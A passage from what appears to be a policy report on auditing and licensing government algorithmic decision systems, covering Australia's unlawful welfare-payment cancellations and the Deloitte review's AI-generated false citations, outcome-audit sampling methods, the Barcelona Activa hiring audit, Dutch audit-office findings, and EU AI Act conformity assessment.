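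A traceability matrix would probably have exposed the fault in 2022. Both agencies told the Ombudsman that they had not changed their procedures or software in response to the new discretion. An assessor comparing the Act with the change log would have found that gap without understanding the whole program.

DEWR had trouble even stopping the software. On 24 September 2024 it paused a different kind of cancellation, for people who had not got back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. Despite the pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks.

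### The Ombudsman's recommendations and what followed

The first report, in August 2025, made seven recommendations. The most important was that DEWR should not resume the cancellations until its policies, processes and systems could ensure that they were lawful. The Ombudsman also told the department to issue the overdue protections framework. The other recommendations asked the two agencies to:

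- state who checks automated systems when a law changes
- train staff every year in how to make valid decisions, including how to use a discretion
- check continuously that the framework complies with the law
- plan how to find errors and put them right, with an option to compensate many people at once
- fix harmful faults quickly and tell the Ombudsman about them promptly

DEWR accepted all seven, and Services Australia accepted the five addressed to it.

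The second report, in December 2025, examined how DEWR was compensating people. The department paid only those it judged would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair. An unlawful cancellation had immediate consequences whatever a lawful decision would have been, and people whom DEWR turned down had to find evidence about events sometimes more than three years old. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. DEWR did not tell people in its first letter when or why it had cancelled their payment. By 1 December, 604 people had received $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each.

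The report's eight recommendations went beyond compensation. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to consider all of a person's losses, including stress, and help people document them before deciding how much to pay. It wanted Services Australia to explain its penalties in plain language, and both agencies to make complaints and reviews easier to understand. Officials had overturned many of the private companies' decisions against jobseekers, and the Ombudsman wanted DEWR to use these cases to find poor performers. DEWR should also improve the companies' record-keeping, stop giving them "moderate" ratings where it lacked data, and act on bad results. The Ombudsman asked both agencies to review the automatic suspension of payments in the Penalty Zone, and ideally to give people five days to respond before a suspension. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepts the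 recommendations that apply to the department.

Only part of the penalty system is paused. Since March 2025 DEWR has also paused payment reductions and cancellations for people who refuse or lose a job, but suspensions have continued. ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations, counted a million suspensions in a year. The Point (2026) reported in January that the government had set aside $44 million to fix known faults and have people make more of the decisions.

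The 964 people may be a small share of those affected. The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that found more than 300,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The report mentions concerns about cancellations for failing to reconnect, the kind that DEWR paused in September 2024, but makes no finding on how many were unlawful.

### Deloitte's review of the software

In December 2024 DEWR hired Deloitte, the consulting firm, to review the framework and its software. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) sets out the main findings. DEWR asked whether the policy, business rules and software delivered what the law required, how well the software worked compared with other large public systems, whether anyone was supervising it properly, and what needed urgent repair. The reviewers read statutes, manuals and technical documents, interviewed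 staff, and analysed the code with the help of a ChatGPT-based tool, which DEWR approved and ran on its own cloud account.

The designers built the software around a rules engine, which keeps business rules separate from the rest of the program so that staff can find and change them. Programmers later bypassed it by writing many changes directly into the code. Over time this left thousands of lines that duplicated or contradicted one another. DEWR had no full record of how the parts fitted together, so every change required manual work across several databases and risked breaking something else.

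Deloitte could not trace the business rules back to the law or even to the department's own policy. The documents mixed rules about people's obligations with rules that kept the software running. Deloitte also found no sign that the software had ever let an official exercise discretion, or that anyone had removed such a feature, so the software seems to have been fully automated from the start.

The review also examined three groups of errors that DEWR had already made public:

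| Error | Reported | People affected | Cause, according to Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faults imposed penalties without a proper basis | July 2023 | 1,165 | The original design misstated the policy |
| A repair to those faults created a new one | February 2024 | 73 | Tangled code and weak testing after changes |
| People moved towards penalties before their assessment was complete | May 2024 | 88 | The original design misstated the policy |

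DEWR called all of these "IT defects", but in the first and third groups the program was doing what its designers had specified. Deloitte said this made it more confident in the program's technical stability but less confident in the rules the program applied. Robodebt's averaging was the same kind of fault. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's IT staff found the first fault in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix until August 2023.

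Deloitte declined to give assurance on the software's decisions, the policy and business rules, or DEWR's supervision of them. The available evidence did not let the reviewers tell others that they could rely on those decisions, but this was not a finding that most decisions were wrong. The software's logic conflicted with the law in places, and nobody could show where the rest of it came from. The department also had no central team responsible for the combined effect of policy and software changes. Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, quotes a passage in Deloitte's longer final report about senior officials responsible for the system. As late as May 2025, some of them did not know about faults that the department's secretary had already described in public.

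Even so, Deloitte advised against shutting down the whole framework. It pointed out that the software handled more than 640,000 cases a month, while known errors had affected only 1,326 people in five years. It put the detected error rate at under 0.01 per cent, compared with 5 to 6.5 per cent for people entering data by hand.

That comparison is misleading. The figure seems to come from dividing 1,326 by every monthly case over five years, about 38 million, most of which involved no penalty. It counts only errors that someone had found, and the system's records made errors hard to find. It also leaves out the 964 people whose payments the agencies cancelled unlawfully, although every cancellation under that section of the Act between April 2022 and July 2024 was an error.

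DEWR chose and paid the reviewer, Deloitte. The same arrangement made auditors lenient in Gujarat, but Deloitte's report was still highly critical. This may be because the department's secretary had already admitted to several faults and paused some of the penalties, so Deloitte had less to lose by confirming the faults.

The review's disclaimers limit what readers can conclude from it. Deloitte described its work as advice, not an audit under Australian standards. The reviewers had limited access to the older code, lacked full documentation of how the program reached its decisions, and could not check live data. They gave no legal opinion, which DEWR was seeking in a separate review. Separating the legal and technical work is risky, because DEWR's lawyers and policy staff had missed the change from "must" to "may" when each group assumed the other understood it. In a good code review, a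 lawyer and a programmer work together from the same table of rules.

### The false references

DEWR published the review in August 2025. Within days, a welfare academic told the Australian Financial Review that some of the works the review cited did not exist. Emails that DEWR later released include the newspaper's questions about two invented books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and an article by another researcher that nobody could find. The review also misquoted the Amato case, in which a woman successfully challenged her Robodebt debt in 2019. DEWR's *TCF Assurance Review* (2025), another set of released emails, shows that Deloitte had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order. The order had no such paragraphs, and the judge had not written the sentences.

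Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance, which oversees the government's consulting contracts. At the end of the project, staff had given generative AI tools a list of sources and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the right style. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI on the code, but not to these uses. In correspondence titled *Urgent response requested*, the DEWR deputy secretary who dealt with the matter complains that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without telling the department that AI was the cause (Rishniw, 2025).

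DEWR's own checks also missed the false references. Three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers in the footnotes, but treated them as formatting problems. The department checked each reference only after the newspaper's enquiry.

Deloitte supplied corrected versions on 26 September, in which it first disclosed that it had used AI to analyse the code. In October 2025 Deloitte's chief executive apologised and admitted that the firm had not followed its review procedures. Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of a newspaper story, says that the firm repaid $98,000 of its $440,000 fee and that the partner responsible was leaving. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the final report, the department replaced the report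 again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

Deloitte maintains that its findings are unaffected, and this is probably right for the main ones. The Ombudsman, working from the agencies' own records and answers, also found that the system ignored the discretion. A false citation about regulatory theory does not change what the code does. The invented quotation is more serious because the review was checking whether an automated welfare system followed the law, and the quotation described the law on such decisions.

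The findings about the code are harder for outsiders to check. A reader can look up a book and discover that it does not exist, but cannot run the program or see the interview records and internal DEWR documents that Deloitte holds. A second team with the same access as Deloitte could take a sample of the findings, locate the relevant code and confirm what it does. This check is important whether a person or an AI tool made the finding.

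### Getting to see the code

Deloitte's trouble with the older code shows that access can be incomplete even when the agency running the system has commissioned the review. An assessor needs the source code, the tables of settings that control it, the business rules, the change log, and a copy of the system on which to run test cases. Talking to the people who maintain the program also helps, since they may be the only ones who know why a strange piece of code is there.

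A supplier may object that its code is a trade secret. A New Jersey appeals court considered this objection in State v. Pickett (2021), a murder case in which the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The defence wanted an expert to read the source code before a judge decided whether to admit the results. The program's maker offered an inspection under very restrictive conditions. It also argued that studies had already validated the program, and that reading all of its roughly 170,000 lines would take years.

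The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the appeals court reversed the decision. It ordered the company to provide the code under a protective order, which lets an expert examine confidential material but not share it. The court noted that reviewers of other DNA programs had found problems that earlier validation had missed. An expert with court-ordered access to one of these programs, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, had found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation.

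The decision is a useful precedent for giving assessors access to code without publishing it. An assessor bound by confidentiality can read a supplier's code with little commercial harm, while competitors have no claim to see it. The same arrangement suits fraud-detection software, whose details could help people evade it. An agency has much less reason to keep rules secret when they merely put a statute into practice. It could publish these business rules in plain language, so that a welfare lawyer could notice a missing "may" without seeing any code.

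Court-ordered review is still a poor substitute for routine access. The defendant in Pickett faced a murder trial and had a strong claim to test the evidence. Someone who loses four weeks of benefit is unlikely to have a lawyer, let alone a software expert. A protective order may also prevent an expert who finds a fault from warning other people it affects. Governments can avoid most of these disputes by writing the assessor's access into the contract before they buy a system, because an agency has much less bargaining power once it depends on the software. Canada's rules on automated decisions partly require such terms.

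### What the code of a learned model leaves out

Code review reveals much less about a learned model, because the result depends mostly on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The code mainly describes how to combine those weights with information about a person.

A very small model might decide which benefit claims to investigate. It multiplies the number of late forms by a weight of 0.3 and the number of address changes by a weight of 0.1, adds the results, and flags any claim that scores more than 1. A claimant with two late forms and three address changes scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the model does not flag the claim. The agency then retrains the model on newer cases, which raises the second weight to 0.2. The same claimant now scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and faces an investigation, although the code has not changed.

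When a model has only two weights, an assessor can read them and ask why moving house should count against anyone. A large neural network may have billions of weights, and few have a meaning that a lawyer could compare with a statute. Even with the small model, an assessor cannot tell from the weights whether people who move often are more likely to cheat or just more likely to rent. The answer depends on the data. If DEWR had trained a model on the private companies' decisions about jobseekers, for example, the model might have learned to repeat the decisions that officials later overturned.

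Code review is still useful for such systems, because ordinary code surrounds the model. An assessor can check which facts about a person go into the model, whether the law allows the agency to use them, what score triggers an investigation, and whether an official can disagree with the result. The jobseeker penalties went wrong in the equivalent code, which acted on a judgement an official had already made. Replacing that official with a learned model would not have changed the unlawful step. But to find out how often the model itself is wrong, and about whom, the assessor has to measure its results on real or realistic cases.

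## Testing what the system does to people

Rules-based programs, like learned models, need an outcome audit, which measures a system's errors and whom they affect. Even a program that follows the law exactly can work from bad data or mislead the officials who use it.

### From a question to a report

Suppose a city pays rent subsidies to 200,000 households. A machine-learning model flags claims that look fraudulent, and last year officials suspended 20,000 payments after a flag. An assessor first chooses the harm to measure. Here, the assessor could count how often the city stops paying households that are entitled to the money, which is more specific than asking whether the model is accurate.

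The assessor then has to define a wrong decision. A suspension might count as wrong whenever the household was entitled to the subsidy, or only when the official had no good reason for suspicion at the time. These definitions could give very different totals, so the assessor should choose one before seeing any results. Forecasts need a different definition, because what one person does can't prove a probability right or wrong. If a model gives each of 100 prisoners a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, about 30 of them will reoffend if the estimates are accurate.

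The assessor should draw a random sample of all suspensions, not just those that people complained about. Two reviewers decide each case separately, without seeing the model's score, which might sway them. To estimate how many frauds the model missed, the assessor also needs a random sample of the claims it did not flag, because the city never investigated those.

Comparisons between groups depend on what the assessor divides by. Suppose immigrants head 100,000 of the households, and officials suspended payments to 15,000 of these but to only 5,000 of the others. If 10 per cent of the suspensions were wrong in each group, the system appears to treat the groups equally. But 1,500 immigrant households wrongly lost their payments, compared with 500 others. The report should give wrongful suspensions both as a share of all suspensions in each group and as a share of all households in each group.

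The model only flags claims, so the assessor also has to find out what officials do with the flags. Records of how often officials disagree with the model are a start. A better test is to give officials old files with known answers and add false flags to some, chosen at random. If they suspend 60 per cent of honest claims that carry a false flag and 10 per cent of similar claims without one, the false flags are causing most of the suspensions among the claims that carry them.

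It also helps to know how well the city would do without the software. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit.

Finally, the report has to show how uncertain the results are. If reviewers find 60 wrong suspensions in a sample of 600, the best estimate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 13 per cent, or roughly 1,600 to 2,500 households a year. The report should also record how often the reviewers disagreed and which files were missing.

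### How many cases are enough

If a system gets a proportion *p* of its decisions wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With an error rate of 1 per cent, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or just over 298, so the assessor needs 299 cases. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

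| Error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is why finding no errors in a small sample proves little. If a system gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, a check of 50 cases has about a 60 per cent chance of finding no errors. Even with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, the same check would find none about one time in 20. At that rate, over 1,100 of the city's 20,000 suspensions would be mistakes.

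Errors are harder to find in a general sample when they fall on a small group. Suppose 2 per cent of claimants have two employers, and a system gets 10 per cent of their cases wrong but makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.2 per cent, so an assessor sampling from all claimants would need 1,497 cases to be reasonably sure of seeing one error. If the assessor suspected a problem with second jobs and sampled only people with two employers, 29 cases would be enough.

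Detecting a difference in error rates between groups takes more cases than spotting an error. If one group has an error rate of 4 per cent and another 2 per cent, an assessor needs about 1,140 cases from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an assessor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold and no real differences exist, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant.

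The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewers can recognise an error. Reviewers who believed Robodebt's income averaging was lawful could have read 299 files and passed them all.

### The employment service in Barcelona

Good overall figures can hide large differences, as an audit of Barcelona Activa illustrates. This city council agency matches jobseekers with vacancies. An analyst turns an employer's request into search terms, enters them into TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and makes a shortlist from the profiles it returns. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined seven stages of this process, from the arrival of a vacancy to the handover of the shortlist. The audit used about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

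Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, and the audit found no statistically significant difference. An assessor who looked only at these totals would have called the service fair. Differences appeared when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by hours and pay:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
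| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, though this threshold has no legal force in Spain. Women did worst in full-time and middle-income jobs. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and a gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors when the audit compared men and women in the same sector.

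The auditors could not determine what caused these differences. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience. Analysts kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people, and employers did not report what happened after they received a shortlist. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The company did not tell the agency or the auditors how its platform ranked people. The unfairness could therefore have come from the candidates' choices, the platform, the analysts, or all three.

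Some of the audit's numbers also need caution. One person can appear in many entries, so 497,000 entries provide less independent evidence than 497,000 people would. The audit reports that 24 per cent of records did not include the person's gender, yet it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together make up nearly all of the 497,000. The two figures presumably come from different sets of records.

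The sampling problem recurs with small groups. None of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates led to the candidate being put forward to an employer, but only about 0.5 per cent of entries for Spanish candidates did. At that rate, there would be about a 23 per cent chance of seeing none in 285. The evidence on shortlisting is stronger, because 3.5 per cent of entries for non-binary candidates reached a shortlist, compared with 11.9 per cent for men. Galdón-Clavell still treats it as only indicative.

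The most surprising gap was that the data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's workforce. The service may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the dataset. Either way, comparing success rates among the people in the data would not have revealed the gap.

### What different kinds of access reveal

Galdón-Clavell had years of records but could not test the platform. An auditor allowed to submit invented profiles to TalentClue could have compared the rankings of paired candidates who differed only in sex. That would have shown how much of the gap came from the software.

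| Access | What an assessor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone, from test cases the assessor chooses | How the system treats those cases, and whether changing one fact changes the answer | Who really applies, and what officials do with the answers |
| Data and documents, including past decisions and interviews | Who was harmed in practice, and what the agency did to prevent it | Often, which part of the process caused the harm |
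| Full access, adding a running copy, the model's internals and its training data | Where an error comes from, and whether a repair would work | The right answer when lawyers disagree, or when nobody recorded what happened to people |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to submit test cases and see the results. The supplier doesn't have to reveal its code or data, and any fault found this way can clearly be attributed to the system. The same test works before launch and after an update. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that such testing cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide enough evidence for someone seeking a legal remedy. They would give auditors more access when the question requires it, but think access to the entire training process is often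 unnecessary.

Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and colleagues (2024), who argue that a rigorous audit needs not only test cases but also access to a model's internals and to information about how its makers developed it and how its users deploy it. Relying on test cases alone is especially hard to justify in government. A supplier may have trade secrets, but these don't include the agency's records of its own decisions, and assessors can learn what happened to real people only from those records.

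Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps a presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. They compare this to the burden of proof in law. The choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose a statute limits a system's error rate to 1 per cent, an assessor checks 299 cases, and the law accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly overturning the presumption. An agency that has to prove the rate is below 1 per cent needs a sample with no errors, while an assessor who has to prove it is above 1 per cent needs a sample with at least seven. If the sample has between one and six errors, neither could prove its case, so the one with the burden of proof loses.

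For a system that can cut off someone's income, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the agency, which can pay for a larger sample if the first is inconclusive. Parliament should make that choice openly, because otherwise a statistician would make it by using a default setting.

### Audits that rely on documents and interviews

Many audits of government AI check whether the agency has sensible controls and measure few or no outcomes. The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 examination of nine algorithms was mainly of this kind. Two of the court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, explain the method in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The auditors read documents and interview staff, then rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An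 ineffective control means a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduces it. The auditors use these ratings to decide whether the algorithm meets the court's requirements on governance, data and models, privacy, and IT security.

The three algorithms that met all the requirements matched traffic fines to number plates, assessed whether drivers were medically fit, and checked the regularity of benefit payments. The most common failure among the others was that nobody knew which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found this at six of the nine organisations. One of the six was the benefits office, which ran the rules for housing benefit. The system containing those rules calculates €15.8 billion a year in various benefits for 5.7 million households, according to a document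 of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

This kind of audit can find a missing safeguard before it hurts anyone, but it doesn't produce an error rate. A well-documented system may still make many mistakes, or the reverse. The result of six failures out of nine also doesn't describe Dutch government algorithms in general. When parliament asked what percentage would fail, the court (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2023) replied that it could not estimate one, because it had deliberately chosen risky algorithms and the government had no complete list from which to draw a fair sample.

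The court has continued this work in its annual audits, which usually cover three algorithms a year, according to Szabó's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In the Netherlands Court of Audit's wider survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experiments. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the AI was performing as expected, sometimes because they had never set a goal. They had listed only 5 per cent of the systems in the public register. They had also abandoned 141 systems, 82 of which they said had worked as well as expected or better.

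*Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the annual audit of the justice ministry by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, reported in May 2026 on iTrechter. The Dutch police use this software to search data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns of suspicious behaviour. In the motorway police team described in the audit, officers decide from experience whether to follow up a car that fits a profile. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. A prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

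But the team did not track what happened after each match, so nobody could calculate how many matches officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. An outcome audit would first have to collect that information. The police had also not done a legally required data protection assessment. In answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the court added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which happens when an apparently neutral pattern picks out one group more often. For about half of the profiles the court examined, the police had not explicitly justified their use of personal data.

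Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to assess both controls and outcomes in a single procedure. Their prototype, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, has four parts. A chart sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring, and a list of interview questions covers everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects. Assessors use a scoring table to rate the work at each stage and its results on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". In the fourth part, a report template, they give the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, which is useful because an agency that withholds evidence gets a poor grade instead of an inconclusive report.

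The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. In six further interviews, former or current practitioners gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model could have missed. The firm had built its tool without properly consulting the staff it was meant to help, and a designer called it "something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an official who used the tool wanted to know its effect on people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some knowledge was lost when people left. Kim and colleagues conclude that outsiders should start reviewing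 a system while it is still an idea, when problems cost less to fix.

The test did not show that the procedure can measure harm. The researchers collected no data on model performance or outcomes in either case, and interviewed nobody who needed housing. Both systems seem to deserve the grade for inadequate access on the prototype's own scale. Most of the practitioners liked the procedure, but the researchers had found them through personal contacts, and a centre sponsored by PwC, a large accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the work.

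### Fixed standards or methods that fit the system

A fixed procedure lets the public compare systems and makes it harder for an agency to choose a test that favours its own. Kim and colleagues want a common standard partly because many organisations lack the resources to develop one themselves. Cen and Alur also prefer tests that work on many systems, because auditors have too little time to design a new test for each.

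Galdón-Clavell objects that a fixed test can miss the harm that matters, and points to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. In a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, only 5 per cent of 391 employers had posted an audit, and 96 per cent of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. Galdón-Clavell blames the narrow test and would have the law require good evidence about outcomes, leaving organisations to choose and justify their methods. But employers with bad results may not have posted them, in which case the fault lies with enforcement.

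Experience with both general frameworks suggests that they need some flexibility. One practitioner told Kim and colleagues that their prototype was too high-level, and a housing official found some of the questions far from how they usually thought. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen likewise say that auditors may have to adjust the Dutch framework to a system's particular risks.

Galdón-Clavell's proposal would be safer if the independent assessor, rather than the agency, chose the method. The law could require a few results for every system, such as the error rate with its margin of uncertainty, the error rates for the main groups, how often officials overrule the software, and how much data is missing. The assessor would add tests for the particular service and publish the plan before seeing any results. In Barcelona, the added tests might have compared full-time and part-time jobs. For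 a pension calculator, they might sample recently widowed people.

### Monitoring a system after the audit

An audit describes a system during one period. In Barcelona, an auditor who examined only 2017 would have described a very different service from one who examined only 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 between those years, although the audit found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to reduce the gap. Part of the fall came from a drop in the overall shortlisting rate, from about 18 to 9 per cent. Halving everyone's chances would also have halved the gap, to about 3.3 points. Something else must have reduced it further, but the cause is not clear from the data.

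The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) called for continuous monitoring. To do this, an agency has to record what the software recommended, what the official did and what then happened to the person. Every month, it checks a random sample of recent decisions and investigates if the number of errors passes a limit set in advance. Galdón-Clavell would make the agency responsible for this work, with outside help, and keep independent audits. The records would also give the next auditor the evidence that was missing in Barcelona.

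Monitoring can be slow to detect a change. Suppose a system normally gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, and the agency checks 100 decisions a month and investigates if it finds six or more errors. A false alarm would occur about once every five years. But if the error rate doubled to 4 per cent, the agency would have only a 21 per cent chance of noticing each month, and would take nearly five months on average. A larger sample or a running total over several months would reveal the change sooner. For a system that can stop someone's income, the extra checking is probably worth the cost.

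Monthly sampling is too slow when a supplier replaces the model behind a service overnight. The agency needs advance notice so it can compare the old and new versions on recent cases before the switch. The assessor should keep some test cases secret, because a supplier that knew them all could tune the model to pass.

The law may also assign monitoring to an organisation that lacks the necessary data. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its supplier, to monitor its performance. But as Galdón-Clavell points out, much of the evidence about what happens to people is in the records of the organisation that uses the system. The contract therefore has to require the supplier to tell the agency using the system and the assessor when the model changes, and the agency to tell the supplier and the assessor who loses a payment afterwards.

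## Requiring approval or a licence before use

An audit that finds serious faults can keep a system out of use only if somebody has the power to stop the agency from launching it. Under an approval scheme, the agency cannot use the software until another body has reviewed the evidence and agreed. The European Union, the Australian state of New South Wales and San Francisco have similar schemes, but the power to refuse has large gaps in each.

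### Three kinds of permission

"Licensing" can refer to three different permissions. A system licence lets an agency use one program for a stated purpose, a supplier licence lets a company sell to government, and an assessor licence lets a person or firm check other people's systems, much as accreditation does.

Only a licence for the system itself lets someone refuse a particular use. Approving suppliers is further removed from the decision to launch. Ontario approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes although its own evaluators had found mistakes in most of their programs' notes. Licensing assessors is further removed still. A 2026 US proposal would license private organisations to verify AI models, but it covers the companies that develop the models, not the agencies that use them. A welfare department could therefore still apply a verified model to the wrong people. If developers also chose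 and paid their verifiers, the proposal would repeat the arrangement that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient.

### How an approval would work

Suppose a department wants to use a machine-learning model to recommend how many hours of home care each applicant should get. Its application for approval would describe the model's purpose, supplier and version, and the number of people affected. It would also name the legal power for everything the model can do to a person, which the Department of Human Services would have struggled to do for Robodebt.

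An assessor the department did not choose then reviews the business rules and the code around the model, and runs an outcome audit on old applications. These tests cannot fully predict how officials will behave when the model advises them on real people, so the licensing body might first permit a trial in which the model can add hours but not cut them.

The licensing body can attach conditions to a licence. It might require the department to start in two regions, record a reason whenever an official cuts someone's hours, and report the results of a monthly sample. It should also require the department to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand. Otherwise it may be unwilling to withdraw the licence, because applicants would be left with no service.

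The licence should expire, and renewal should require a new assessment. A major change to the system should end the licence sooner, so "major" must be defined in advance. Retraining the model by an agreed method might need only a repeat of the original tests. Letting the system set hours without an official, or using it for disability care as well, would need new approval. If the system stops meeting its conditions, the licensing body can set a deadline for repairs and withdraw the licence if the department misses it.

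### Who does the checking under EU law

The EU's AI Act contains most of these steps. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider has to show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider is usually the supplier, but an agency that builds its own system can be one too. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current rules on who does the checking:

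| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | An outside body |
| Other listed uses, including public benefits, policing and migration | The provider alone |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

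The outside assessor, called a notified body, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. In self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, no outsider takes part, so a model that helps decide who gets a welfare payment can go into use across Europe after only its supplier has assessed it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that the Commission can extend outside assessment to uses that now need only self-assessment. It can do this without a new Act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

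A provider can normally choose any notified body. But if the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions are going to use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority, a public regulator that enforces the Act, acts as the notified body. The article does not explain why, but there are two likely reasons. A private assessor that wants repeat business has a motive to be lenient about a system that could lead to someone's arrest or deportation, and governments are reluctant to show a private firm how the police identify suspects. A drawback is that the regulator may later have to take action against a system it approved.

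This exception only determines who the outside assessor is if one is required. Once official standards exist, a supplier that has applied them in full can assess its own facial recognition system, even one meant for the police.

The standards therefore have great influence. European standards organisations write them, and a system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The Commission can write its own specifications in some circumstances, for example if the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights and no suitable standard is expected soon.

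A notified body's certificate for one of the listed uses lasts at most four years, and extending it requires a reassessment. Any system that has been through a conformity assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal. Self-assessed systems have no such certificate that could expire or be withdrawn by an assessor.

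Under the Osborne Clarke text of the Act, the Commission can investigate whether an assessor (a "notified body") is competent and, if the member state does not act, suspend or withdraw the assessor's designation. Certificates the assessor has issued can then remain valid for a time if another notified body takes responsibility for the systems and finishes its own assessment within 12 months.

Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the rules for the listed uses do not apply until December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that this year's amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. The Act may over-regulate in this way and still check public-benefits systems too little, because a supplier may have to produce extensive documentation that no outsider reads before launch.

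### Advice in New South Wales

New South Wales has an expert committee that reviews its agencies' riskier AI proposals. Agencies have had to use the state's AI assessment framework since March 2022, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024). Under the rules it describes, an agency rated its own system and sent it to the committee if the risk was still mid-range or higher after safeguards. Brookes, in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, reported a dozen assessments in the committee's first year, including one of a facial matching project meant to speed up checks on people who work with children. All of the projects needed changes to pass.

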